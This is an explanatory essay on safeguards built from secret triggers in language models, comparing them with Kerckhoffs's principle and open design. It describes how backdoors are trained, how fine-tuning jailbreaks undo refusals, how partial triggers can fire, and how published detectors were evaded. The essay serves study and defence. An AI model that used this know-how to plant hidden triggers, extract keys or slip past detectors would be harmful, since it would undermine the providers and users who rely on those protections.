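# Safety mechanisms that depend on a secret trigger

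## What a hidden-trigger safeguard is

A hidden-trigger safeguard is a protective behaviour that the owner or provider of an AI model trains into it and ties to a secret input, the trigger. When the trigger appears in its input text, the model switches from its ordinary behaviour to a trained alternative. Depending on the design, it may start refusing dangerous requests, release knowledge it otherwise withholds, or give a reply that shows who made the model. Most proposals concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Designers borrowed the technique from an attack on machine learning.

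The protection may end when an attacker learns the trigger. Security engineers have argued about designs with this weakness since the telegraph, and the terms of that argument apply fairly well to AI models.

### Models and access to them

A language model takes in text, assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and samples from those probabilities to produce its reply. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that store what it has learned and determine which continuations are likely. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer gets an altered model without ever receiving its weights.

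An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, like anyone who uses a chatbot through a website. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and so can inspect and change its internals, but may still lack things the owner has. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) assumes a white-box attacker who has the whole model but not the training data or the separate detector that the owner runs beside it.

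An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, so everyone has white-box access to it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only several months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, notes that developers cannot recall a model once they have released it.

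### The two-case rule

Suppose a pharmacy chain trains its customer chat assistant to change its behaviour when its input contains the phrase "copper heron". Customers have no reason to type those words, and without them the assistant behaves like any other. The link between the phrase and the changed behaviour is a backdoor.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the rule down in two cases. Let x be the input, y a possible reply, and T the trigger. The model's probability of giving reply y is then

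p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x), if x contains T

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x), otherwise

Here pᵇ is the baseline distribution of replies the model would ordinarily give, and pᵗ is the target distribution the trainer wanted the trigger to produce. The target can be as narrow as one fixed sentence or as broad as a general way of answering.

Training produces this split with two piles of examples. One holds ordinary questions with ordinary answers. The other holds questions with the trigger added, each paired with the answer that the trainer wants in that case. In the recipe that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, give for protective uses, training minimises the sum

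(average error on the ordinary pile) + λ × (average error on the trigger pile)

where λ is a number that sets how much the trigger pile counts. The ordinary pile matters as much as the other, because it keeps the model from changing its behaviour when the phrase is absent. Nobody writes a line of code that looks for "copper heron". The model learns to detect the phrase in the course of training, and the detector ends up spread through the weights along with everything else.

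Backdoors began as sabotage. Li and colleagues trace them to BadNets, a 2017 demonstration on image recognition in which an attacker added altered examples to the training data so that a hidden pattern in a picture made the model give the answer the attacker chose. The two-case rule is the same whether the trainer is a saboteur or the model's owner. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, therefore want researchers to drop the flattering label "positive backdoor" and use "Secret Alignment", a neutral name for any hidden link between trigger and behaviour. They would presume such a link insecure until strict tests show otherwise.

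Useful triggers don't have to be secret, and an openly documented one is not a hidden-trigger safeguard. Li and colleagues describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent, with "[Safety Mode]" as an example, and one of their four uses, a phrase that changes the model's style, has no protective purpose. But their benchmark also includes secret phrases that make a model identify its maker. These count as hidden-trigger safeguards because their value depends on outsiders not knowing them.

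### Four kinds of safeguard

The pharmacy chain could put "copper heron" to work in four ways.

A provider could use a secret phrase to turn protection on. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests whenever the phrase, such as "copper heron", is present, and the provider silently adds it before each customer's message. BackdoorAlign, which Li and Kim call SafeTrigger, works this way. It is meant to protect against customers of a fine-tuning service who upload harmful examples that weaken the model's refusals.

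The phrase could instead unlock restricted content. Pharmacists who type "copper heron" would get dosing details for controlled drugs, while everyone else would get a refusal or a general answer. SudoLM uses this kind of design.

As a model fingerprint, the phrase would identify the model's owner. If the chain suspects that a rival's assistant is a copy of its own, it types "copper heron" and checks for the agreed reply. Instructional Fingerprinting works this way, and the link between phrase and reply is meant to survive any fine-tuning the copier has done.

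The last use is a trap, in which the attacker supplies the trigger unintentionally. Attackers often look for a model's weak spots with a search program that alters an input step by step toward a wrong answer. Shan and colleagues planted an artificial weak spot that such a search would find more easily than any natural one. They worked with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, and used a small patch of pixels as the trigger. The owner records the average pattern of activity the patch causes inside the network, compares every incoming picture with that record, and raises an alarm when the match is too close. Across six standard attack methods, at least 94 percent of the attackers' doctored pictures used the planted weak spot. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) applies the idea to text classifiers, with "queen gambit" as a sample trap phrase. Both works concern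 classifiers, so a trap in a chatbot like the pharmacy's is an extrapolation.

| Use of the trigger | Who supplies it | What the model does without it | What an attacker gains by learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns protection on | The provider, with every request | Behaves as its latest training left it, which may be unsafe | A precise target: training examples that pair the trigger with harmful answers |
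| Unlocks restricted content | An authorised user | Refuses or answers in general terms | The restricted content |
| Identifies the owner | The owner, when checking a suspected copy | Answers normally | A way to train the fingerprint out, or to block the telltale reply |
| Sets a trap | The attacker, unknowingly | Works normally | A chance to steer the search around the trap |

The harm from a leak varies considerably from row to row. A leaked unlocking phrase gives an attacker immediate access to everything it unlocks, and using it takes no skill. A leaked protective phrase is of little use to an attacker without access to the training data, because the provider keeps adding the phrase whether or not outsiders know it.

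### Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's maxim

The classic rule about secrets in security comes from the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. His *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over the telegraph. Three concern convenience: the cipher should suit the telegraph, be easy to use, and need only one person to carry and operate it. The other three concern security. The cipher should be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory. It should not need to be secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. Its users should be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

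When Kerckhoffs demanded that a cipher "not require secrecy", he was referring to the material part of the system, meaning the tables, code books and devices that many people must handle. He expressly excluded the key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the method, as public knowledge.

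Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, turned the rule into a mathematical assumption. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), he supposed that "the enemy knows the system being used". A system, in this theory, is a family of possible scrambling operations, and a key picks out one of them. The enemy knows the family and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. A system with only one possible key therefore has no secrecy, because an enemy who knows the system knows everything the intended reader knows.

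Shannon's assumption is easy to apply to trained triggers. Shan and colleagues grade attackers by what they know about the trap. A "static" attacker doesn't know it exists, a "skilled" attacker knows that the model contains traps but not what they look like, and an "oracle" knows them in full detail. The skilled attacker matches the enemy Shannon assumed. A safeguard that defeats only the static attacker relies on obscurity, meaning that its protection comes from attackers not knowing how it works.

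### What separates a key from obscurity

Every hidden-trigger safeguard keeps something secret, as does every good cipher. To tell whether the secret is a key, we can ask whether it is exactly specified, whether it is hard to guess when the attacker knows everything else, and whether its owner can change it easily. The last two questions come almost directly from Kerckhoffs's and Shannon's conditions. The first hardly arose for ciphers because the answer was obvious.

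A trained model may respond to only part of its trigger, whereas an ordinary password check rejects an entry with one wrong character. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on models whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which the models read as five tokens, or fragments of text. They drew a hundred random subsets of the tokens at each size and counted how often the backdoor still fired. In the smallest model, one token was enough about half the time, and that token could be just a vertical bar. Models built on Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, often responded to three or more tokens, while those built on Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. They had planted these backdoors to imitate attacks, and a designer who wanted a sharper boundary could presumably add near misses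 to the training examples that lack the trigger. Still, the two-case rule is an idealisation, because inputs similar to the secret trigger can also activate the behaviour.

A trigger is easier to guess if part of it is enough to set off the backdoor. Suppose an attacker knows that the pharmacy's trigger consists of two words from a list of 10,000. There are 100 million ordered pairs, which is few for a computer with unlimited access to the model but many for someone typing into a website that limits requests. If either word alone sets off the backdoor, the attacker needs at most 10,000 tries. A string of twenty random letters would have about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, if the model requires all twenty.

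Keeping the design secret adds relatively little protection. Shannon considered a codebreaker who does not know which of three types of cipher the sender used, and he treated the type as part of the key. If the three types have equally many keys, not knowing the type triples the number of possibilities, whereas a simple substitution cipher alone has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Similarly, an attacker who does not know whether the pharmacy's trigger is a phrase, a code number or an odd piece of punctuation has three searches to do instead of one.

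A trained trigger also differs from a cipher key in that publishing the rest of the system may help someone guess it. A cipher's method reveals nothing about the key a particular sender will pick, but training on the trigger shapes a model's weights, which may then carry traces of it. For an open-weight model, "everything else" includes those weights.

The remaining question, whether the secret is easy to replace, gets less attention than it should. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the introduction to a reprint of Kerckhoffs's article, notes that people remember his demand for an open system but often forget the clause about changing keys. Kerckhoffs thought it essential to be able to change keys, but warned against relying on this during the disruptions of a long campaign. Petitcolas takes the two requirements together as general advice that a system should have few secrets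 and make each easy to replace, since any secret is a possible point of failure.

A trigger is harder to replace than a password, because the owner has to train the model again instead of editing one record. The amount of training depends on the design. By Li and Kim's count, BackdoorAlign needs about ten trigger examples and SudoLM well over a thousand. An owner who keeps the model on its own servers can replace the trigger if it can afford the training, and Shan and colleagues expect an owner whose detector leaks to reset both detector and trap. If the weights are public, the owner can't replace the trigger in copies already downloaded, which will respond to the old one for as long as anyone runs them unaltered.

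Advocates of open design think a safeguard should still work when everything about it except a true key is public, and they doubt that a trained trigger counts as a key. Others consider it a key and reply that hiding it is no more objectionable than hiding a password, since the method itself can be public. Those who defend secrecy as one layer of protection do not need the trigger to be a key. They value secrecy because it makes attackers spend more time and effort, and they rely on other protections for the rest.

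## The case for open design

Open design has been on the standard list of computer security rules since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for computers shared by many people in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Reviewers can then study the mechanism without putting anyone's key at risk, and sceptical users can check that the system is good enough for their purpose. They also argued that nobody can realistically keep a system secret once many people have copies of it.

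Later writers added other arguments for open design. These are independent, and some count more than others against a safeguard like the pharmacy's "copper heron", so it helps to consider them separately.

### Secrets that nobody can take back

Once a secret leaks, it cannot be made secret again, so cryptographers use secrets that are easy to replace. The security specialist Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, points out that a key is short, easy to pass on and easy to change, and that it is the only secret component of the system. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, adds that a designer can limit the damage from losing a key by using different keys at different times and places. A secret method has none of these advantages. According to *Security Through Obscurity*, from CERIAS, Purdue University's security centre, a secret algorithm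 gives little or no protection once attackers discover it, and its owner cannot repair it.

In two robberies within hours of each other, thieves in Sydney took master keys that could each open and start every train in the metropolitan area. Schneier's *The Keys to the Sydney Subway* describes such "global secrets" as poor security. They allow no gradations of access, and they fail badly because anyone who gets the secret gets access to everything it protects. If the pharmacy chain gives all its pharmacists the same unlocking phrase, that phrase is also a global secret. The chain can't withdraw it from one dismissed pharmacist without retraining the model and telling everybody else the new phrase.

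Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, turns this into a rule that designers should have as few secrets as possible. Airline security is fragile because it depends on dozens of secrets that different groups hold, from the design of the cockpit door to the settings of the bomb-sniffing equipment, and the leak of any one could be enough to defeat it. A hidden trigger seems to fit Schneier's rule because it is a single phrase, but the phrase can leak from the training examples and, if the provider adds it to every customer's message, from the software that adds it.

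### What the locksmiths knew

Secrecy can also hide a design's flaws from the people who rely on it while attackers learn of them anyway. *Internet Shield* (Schneier, 2003) illustrates this with door locks. In a master-keyed building, each tenant's key opens one office and the janitor's key opens all of them. In early 2003 a researcher at AT&T published a way for anyone with a single office key, and access to the lock it fits, to make a master key. Locksmiths had known about this weakness for more than a century and had not told the public.

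Their customers therefore went on buying the weak design. Several master-key systems resist this kind of copying, but few buildings have them because few customers knew they had a reason to ask for one. The silence probably hindered thieves less than it hindered customers. Schneier argues that such methods circulate among criminals as folklore, and cites a thief who stole $1.5 million in jewels in 1994 after making a master key to hotel safe-deposit boxes. Schneier doesn't establish that the thief used the method the researcher later published, but the theft shows that at least one criminal could make a master key nine years before the public learned how a tenant might.

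Something similar happened with the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. In 1995 Steven Bellovin published a paper on how intruders could use the system to break into machines. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, cite this as an extreme case of attackers knowing about a problem long before most defenders did. They think the gap probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the system.

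Openness has also caused harm. A British researcher published code that exploited a hole in a Microsoft database program, and six months later the SQL Slammer worm used the same hole, disrupting Seattle's emergency phone network and much of Bank of America's network of 13,000 cash machines. Schneier replies that Microsoft had already released a patch when the hole became public. He adds that software companies denied such holes and left them open before researchers routinely published them. His reply is fair where a patch exists. But if thousands of people have already downloaded a model with a faulty trigger, publishing the flaw can warn them but can't fix their copies.

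### Review, and confidence without it

Protection is harder to check than a calculator's addition, because the mechanism has to prevent every unauthorised use. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that proving it does so would require anticipating every possible threat. Ordinary users seldom try the routes an intruder would, so flaws can go unnoticed until somebody looks for them. Outsiders who don't share the designer's assumptions are often the best people to look.

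Schneier wrote in 2002 that outsiders had found flaws in every cryptographic system he could think of that was developed in secret and later disclosed. This is one expert's recollection rather than a count, and he also says that almost all cryptographic systems are insecure, which presumably includes many open ones. Publication still helps because a community can work on a design for years and, if necessary, discard it before anyone depends on it.

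A trained trigger is harder to review than a cipher. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple enough to inspect line by line. Reviewers can't inspect a trained trigger this way because training spreads its detector through the model's weights, so they mostly have to test the model's behaviour from outside. A reviewer who doesn't know the phrase can ask the pharmacy's assistant thousands of questions without seeing what "copper heron" does. The chain could address this by publishing its method and training a demonstration model, with a throwaway trigger, for reviewers to attack. Academic proposals already come close to this, which is why Li and Kim could retest three of them.

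Another of the 1975 principles, fail-safe defaults, affects which flaws people notice. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to refuse access unless the system finds a reason to grant it. A mistake in such a system usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains. When a system allows everything except what it recognises as forbidden, a mistake usually lets in someone who should have been refused, and nobody hears about it. If the pharmacy's model fails to recognise its unlocking phrase, a pharmacist will call within the hour to report it. If a model fails to recognise a phrase that turns protection on, it may answer a dangerous request. A protective phrase is therefore more likely to fail unnoticed, although an unlocking phrase does more harm if it leaks.

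Without review, people tend to take the existence of a mechanism as evidence that it works. Makers of fingerprint readers had claimed for years that fooling their devices with a fake finger was almost impossible. In the same 2002 newsletter, Schneier reported that Tsutomu Matsumoto, a Japanese cryptographer, and his students at Yokohama National University had made fake fingers from gelatin, using about $10 worth of household supplies. The fakes fooled all eleven commercial readers the team tried, and they worked about 80 percent of the time, even when the team copied the print from glass the finger had touched.

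In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe a similar pattern in anonymisation, the attempt to hide people's identities in a set of records while keeping the records useful. Some organisations took the available techniques as permission to publish sensitive data. In a series of studies around the 2000s, researchers then identified people in supposedly anonymous records, including data that AOL and Netflix had released. Organisations became more cautious only after these demonstrations. The theory also improved when Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. This mathematical framework lets designers reason precisely about certain risks of re-identification and the trade-offs involved in reducing them.

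### Mechanisms that users did not ask for

A hidden mechanism can endanger a product's users. Master keying is convenient for the landlord but puts tenants at risk. A neighbour can turn an office key into a master key only because every lock in the building must also open with the janitor's key.

The Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s, raised the same problem on a larger scale. It was supposed to encrypt phone calls while letting the authorities decrypt them. The National Security Agency developed both the Clipper protocol and its cipher, Skipjack, and Schneier lists both among the secretly developed designs in which outside cryptographers later found flaws. The objection to a built-in way around the cipher is that it adds a place for flaws besides the cipher itself, for the benefit of someone other than the user.

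A company that builds a product on a model with an undisclosed trigger is unlikely to discover the behaviour in its own tests, and it can't warn its customers about something it doesn't know is there. Protective and malicious backdoors also work the same way, since both make the model behave differently when the trigger is present. If providers routinely plant triggers for good reasons, an auditor who finds one can no longer assume it is a defect and has to find out who put it there and why. Li and Kim acknowledge that respectable uses of backdoors may lower the barrier to malicious ones, but they argue that a neutral name, measurable properties and enforceable standards are a better response than moral labels.

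The hazard is much greater with a phrase that unlocks a model than with one that only makes it refuse. A provider can answer much of the objection by disclosing that the model contains a trigger and what the trigger does, while keeping the phrase private. This also follows Kerckhoffs's rule, provided the phrase is good enough to count as a key.

### Where secrecy helps, and where openness is difficult

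Hall and colleagues criticize obscurity but concede that the idea behind it is "in a technical sense correct". If designers build in the best protections available and then decline to explain them, attackers may have a harder time, because they first have to work out how the system operates. Hall and colleagues object to relying on this, which is risky at best and creates a false sense of security at worst. They add that, over the years, opacity also tends to weaken designs indirectly, because it keeps away the people who would have reported faults.

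Publishing a design is not always worthwhile. Schneier thinks it works so well in cryptography because many people can and will evaluate the designs, and because others on the same side are building similar systems and can learn from the mistakes. He would not want a government to publish its missile guidance algorithms, since few friendly outsiders could use them and potential enemies could. By this standard, the methods behind hidden-trigger safeguards seem worth publishing. Researchers already build and break them, and companies that sell fine-tuning face much the same threat from customers who upload harmful examples.

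However, openness is harder to achieve for a trained model than for a cipher. Hall and colleagues note that conventional security usually separates a system's design clearly from the private data inside it, whereas a model's behaviour depends on its training data. A hidden trigger removes that separation completely, because the examples that teach the model to recognise "copper heron" have to contain the phrase. The pharmacy chain can publish its training recipe but not its full training set, so outsiders can build a similar model but can't reproduce the exact one customers are using. A strict advocate of open design might reject trained triggers for this reason alone, though a more moderate one could accept the similar model as a fair test of the method.

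### The trapdoor defence and its break

Machine learning researchers have also tried hidden defences, often in image classifiers. To make a classifier err, an attacker usually follows its gradient, a calculation that shows which small changes to a picture would increase the error fastest. Many defences interfered with this calculation, either by inserting a processing step that has no usable gradient or by training the model so that its gradients were very small. This approach, known as gradient obfuscation, made the model's weak spots harder to find but did not remove them.

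Some defences add a step that blocks the gradient calculation attackers use to work out how to change a picture. Attackers soon got round this. A 2018 technique called BPDA replaces the step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Other methods don't use gradients, and instead try small random changes and keep track of which ones help. Shan and colleagues, reviewing this history, describe many proposed defences that each proved vulnerable to stronger attacks.

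Their own pixel-patch trap, or trapdoor, was an attempt to break this pattern by adding a weakness and watching it instead of hiding the natural ones. Each category they wanted to protect got its own patch. The average activity that a patch causes in a late layer of the network is a list of numbers, the trapdoor's signature. When a new picture arrives, the detector computes

similarity = (h · S) / (‖h‖ ‖S‖)

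where h is the activity that the picture causes and S is the signature. The result is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction, and the detector raises an alarm if it exceeds a chosen threshold.

The defence did well in its designers' tests, including some demanding ones. In one, the attacker knew the trapdoor exactly, trained it out of a copy of the model, and prepared doctored pictures on the cleaned copy. In another, the attacker had the original model from before the trapdoor was added. Pictures prepared on these clean models fooled the protected model less than 7 percent of the time.

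After a conference had accepted the work, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, offered to test it. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports that he broke the defense within two and a half hours of first inspecting the code. A doctored picture has to fool the classifier without resembling the signature. Carlini's attack alternated between these goals so that progress on one did not undo progress on the other. When set to wrongly flag 10 percent of normal pictures, the detector caught none of the doctored ones. The designers had reported that, against earlier attacks, the detector would rate a random doctored picture as more suspicious than a random normal one at least 97 percent of the time. Against Carlini's attack, it did so about 2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

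Shan and colleagues had already tried a simpler version of this attack, which combines both goals in a single score, and it had failed. When Carlini tried the same formulation, the detector did slightly worse than chance, and he could not explain why his result differed. This is a strong argument for outside review, because the designers had tried the right attack and were reassured when it failed.

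Carlini also broke the defence without knowing the signature. A trapdoor works because ordinary attacks end up resembling its signature. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore run ordinary attacks on it, average the activity they cause, and use the result in place of the secret signature. The more reliably the trapdoor detects attacks, the better this estimate should be.

Shan and colleagues responded by having the detector compare only a random sample of the network's neurons, which the owner could keep changing, and by giving each category several trapdoors. Carlini did not analyse the amended scheme. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, used a refinement of Carlini's approach to test a version with randomised neurons. When the detector was set to flag 5 percent of normal pictures,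 every attack succeeded, compared with 2 percent in the original evaluation. When it was set to flag half of normal pictures, more than nine in ten attacks still succeeded. The designers confirmed that the doctored pictures evaded their detector. The same approach defeated three other published detectors.

These breaks leave some questions about secrecy open. Bryniarski and colleagues gave the attacker the detector as well as the model, whereas Shan and colleagues had assumed that the owner could keep the detector hidden. The test is fair by Kerckhoffs's principle, but it doesn't show how the amended defence would fare against an attacker without the detector. Carlini's attack without the signature was only on the original version. The results also concern a trap in an image classifier. A phrase like "copper heron" isn't designed to attract attackers, so they can't estimate it by running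 ordinary attacks and averaging the results, though they may have other ways to find it. The lesson that carries over most directly is that designers' own tests are weak evidence of security, since this defence survived its designers' best efforts and someone else broke it in an afternoon.

### Who has to prove what

Li and Kim apply this lesson to language models. Because they presume a hidden trigger insecure until tested, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that it protects something. They ask for evidence on six properties:

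- **Effectiveness:** whether the trigger consistently produces the intended behaviour.
- **Harmlessness:** whether the model works as well as before when the trigger is absent.
- **Persistence:** whether the link survives further training.
- **Efficiency:** how much data and computing the method needs.
- **Robustness:** whether the link holds up when inputs vary or an attacker tries to get around it.
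- **Reliability:** what unintended risks appear once people use the system.

They also want designers to state their assumptions about the attacker, and to say whether a failure would leak restricted content, let someone override the policy or degrade the service for ordinary users. They retested three published designs and think the brittleness they found justifies distrusting such designs by default.

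Li and Kim don't call for a ban on secret triggers. Some critics would prefer encryption, ordinary access controls and monitoring, which can give stronger guarantees. Li and Kim don't want triggers to replace these, but they expect people to adopt triggers anyway as an easy extra layer, and they want claims about them to be testable. They argue that a good benchmark score is not sufficient, though other researchers may disagree, because a trigger can look effective under a narrow test and then fail after more fine-tuning or under deliberate probing.

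An advocate of open design would specify more precisely what the attacker knows. Under Shannon's maxim, testers should know the method, the kind of trigger and the training recipe, but not the trigger itself. A provider that tests its safeguard only on people who have never heard of it will learn little about how well it works once people know about it.

Arguably, no safeguard, open or secret, can fully meet this burden, because nobody can prove that every route in is closed. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. When a design violates one, they wanted the designer to review it carefully and make sure that the potential trouble is either accounted for or unimportant. For a hidden-trigger safeguard, this would mean explaining what still protects the system after the trigger leaks. If the pharmacy chain can't explain this for its unlocking phrase,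 it should probably keep the dosing details out of the model and put them behind an ordinary login.

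## The case that a secret trigger is a key

A defender of secret triggers can accept Kerckhoffs's principle and argue that the published designs already follow it. Researchers have described the training methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, and a provider who uses one keeps only a short string secret. If that string is "copper heron", the pharmacy chain has chosen a weak key, just as a person might choose a weak password, and it should pick a better one.

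The designers' own terms fit this argument. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls its trigger a "SUDO key", and *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls its trigger a "confidential private key". But a string counts as a key only if it is exactly specified, hard to guess and easy to replace, and the designs differ in how well they meet these conditions.

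### Defending a fine-tuning service

BackdoorAlign protects a fine-tuning service from customers who upload examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which training on ten such examples, five times each, was enough to compromise an OpenAI model and cost less than $0.20.

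The provider runs the training, so it can mix in safety examples, which pair harmful questions with refusals, but it needs many of them to undo the damage. BackdoorAlign makes a small number more effective by marking them with the same secret prefix, 150 tokens that the provider draws at random. The prefix goes at the start of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Wang and colleagues used 11 marked examples, one for each category of harm in their test, against 100 harmful examples from the customer. After training, the provider silently adds the prefix to every query, whether or not it looks harmful.

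Training minimises the sum

Σ −log p(a | s, u) + Σ −log p(a | k‖s, u)

where the first part runs over the customer's examples and the second over the provider's. Here u is the user's question, s the system prompt, a the answer given in the example, and k‖s the secret prefix followed by the system prompt. Each term is large when the model gives the example's answer a low probability.

The customer's examples train the model to answer harmful questions, while the provider's train it to refuse them. Without the prefix, the two sets would contradict each other, and the customer's hundred examples would tend to outweigh the provider's eleven. With the prefix k added to the provider's examples, the model can fit both sets by refusing when k is present and complying when it is absent. Wang and colleagues think the harmful examples could even strengthen the link between k and refusal, since they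 show the model how to behave without k.

They tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| After the attack, with no defence | 94.91% | 75.64% |
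| After the attack, with ordinary safety examples | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| After the attack, with the secret prefix | 3.64% | 14.91% |

The test had 275 questions, so the defended Llama model answered only one more than it had before the attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo recovered less fully, answering 41 questions compared with 15 before the attack. The scoring was crude, because it counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot" as a success for the attacker. However, GPT-4 also rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and its ratings put the conditions in the same order.

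Two further tests on the Llama model show that the defense depends on the trained link between the prefix and safe responses, not just on the prefix's odd-looking text. Adding the prefix to a model trained with ordinary safety examples lowered attack success only from 34.91 to 33.09 percent. Leaving the prefix off the defended model raised it from 3.64 to 26.18 percent.

A real attacker would probably hide the harmful examples among harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed the hundred harmful examples with a thousand dialogue-summarising examples, the Llama model learned to summarise but also answered 72 percent of harmful requests. Adding ordinary safety examples reduced this to about 23 percent, and adding marked ones reduced it to about 11 percent, with little effect on the summaries. Honest customers can weaken refusals too. Training on the summaries alone doubled the model's attack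 success rate to 6.55 percent, and adding 55 marked examples cut it to 0.73 percent.

These results are from 2024, on models now several generations old. They show that the method can work when the attacker isn't trying to defeat it, but they are weak evidence about how it would perform on a current commercial model. They are also the designers' own results, and independent retests were less favourable.

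### Why the prefix is random

Wang and colleagues wanted a prefix that would not change the meaning of a query and that customers could not easily guess. They give "You are a helpful assistant" as an example of a bad choice. A customer who guessed the prefix could put it in front of harmful examples before uploading them. The training data would then contain the prefix followed by harmful answers as well as by refusals, so the prefix would no longer indicate when the model should refuse. To do this, the customer would have to guess the prefix before or between training runs.

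They also tried meaningful prefixes on the Llama model. Llama 2's default system prompt, which is public, gave an attack success rate of 7.64 percent, compared with 3.64 percent for the random tokens. They suggest that the model learns random tokens more easily because they are so unlike ordinary text. In this test, a public prefix gave most of the protection. Secrecy is meant to stop a customer who deliberately tries to break the link, but none of the attackers in these experiments knew the prefix.

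Wang and colleagues tried prefixes of 10 to 250 tokens and found that attack success fell as the prefix grew, then levelled off at around 150 tokens. Even ten random tokens would be very hard to guess, so the benefit of a longer prefix had more to do with training than with preventing guesses.

The paper prints the whole 150-token prefix, which begins "nuevaidge Formula". Liu and colleagues illustrate SudoLM with a key that starts the same way, perhaps because the two papers share two authors. Neither case breaks Kerckhoffs's rule, because the printed strings are only examples and a real provider should generate its own. A company that copied the example along with the method would be using a publicly known key, like someone who never changes a router's factory password.

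BackdoorAlign's secret prefix is easier to replace than most trained triggers. The provider already trains a separate model for each customer, so it could draw a new prefix for each job by retraining on 11 short examples. A leak would then affect only one customer's model, and the next training run would replace the leaked prefix. This is fairly close to how cryptographers use keys.

### An access key inside the model

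With SudoLM, everyone can ask about public topics, but the model discusses a restricted subject only when the system prompt contains the key, a string of ten random tokens. Li and Kim's threat model is an attacker who has black-box access but lacks the key. The model should respond to that attacker as though it had never learned the restricted material.

Liu and colleagues train it with direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model two replies to the same question and teaches it to favour one. For each pair, training minimises

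−log σ( β log [f(y₁) / f₀(y₁)] − β log [f(y₂) / f₀(y₂)] )

where y₁ is the preferred reply and y₂ the rejected one. The model in training gives a reply probability f(y), and a frozen copy from before training gives it f₀(y). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The key decides which reply is which. When a restricted question comes with the key, the detailed answer is y₁ and a refusal is y₂, and without the key they change places.

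The main test used about 7,300 questions from patients, with doctors' replies, taken from an online medical forum, and a fifth of them were kept for evaluation. A correct response meant answering public questions, refusing medical ones without the key and answering them with it. The version built on Llama 3, with eight billion weights, responded correctly 99.8 percent of the time. With the key, its medical answers scored about as well as those of a model simply trained on the same material.

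A finer-grained test was harder. Liu and colleagues first taught the models facts about 200 invented authors and then restricted the facts about a tenth of them. Accuracy ranged from about 95 to 98 percent, but a model that ignored the key and always refused the restricted questions would have scored about 91 percent, because most of the test questions were public.

To test guessing, they tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every restricted question. They conclude that only an exact match unlocks the model. But they chose the wrong keys at random, so these would have had few if any tokens in common with the real one. The test rules out lucky guesses of that kind, but not access by someone who has most of the key. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoors they planted, so partial keys would be worth testing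 here too.

SudoLM's weak point is replacing the key. Everybody uses the same one, which is also the drawback of Sydney's train keys. Liu and colleagues more or less acknowledge this. They list the single fixed key as a limitation where credentials need frequent updates, and they warn that a leaked key could expose restricted information. They call for secure key management and suggest that later versions could have several keys for different groups of users.

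### Proving where a model came from

Instructional Fingerprinting deals with an attacker who already has the model. A publisher releases a model under a licence, and someone fine-tunes it on private data and passes it off as their own. The copier may release the altered model's weights or only let customers query it. The publisher doesn't know what data the copier used.

Xu and colleagues train ten keys into a model. Each key combines a random string, drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, with an instruction that marks it as a fingerprint. The model learns to answer all ten with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Fifty ordinary examples are added to keep it from producing nonsense on other prompts. Training a model with 13 billion weights on all sixty examples takes under a minute on one high-end chip.

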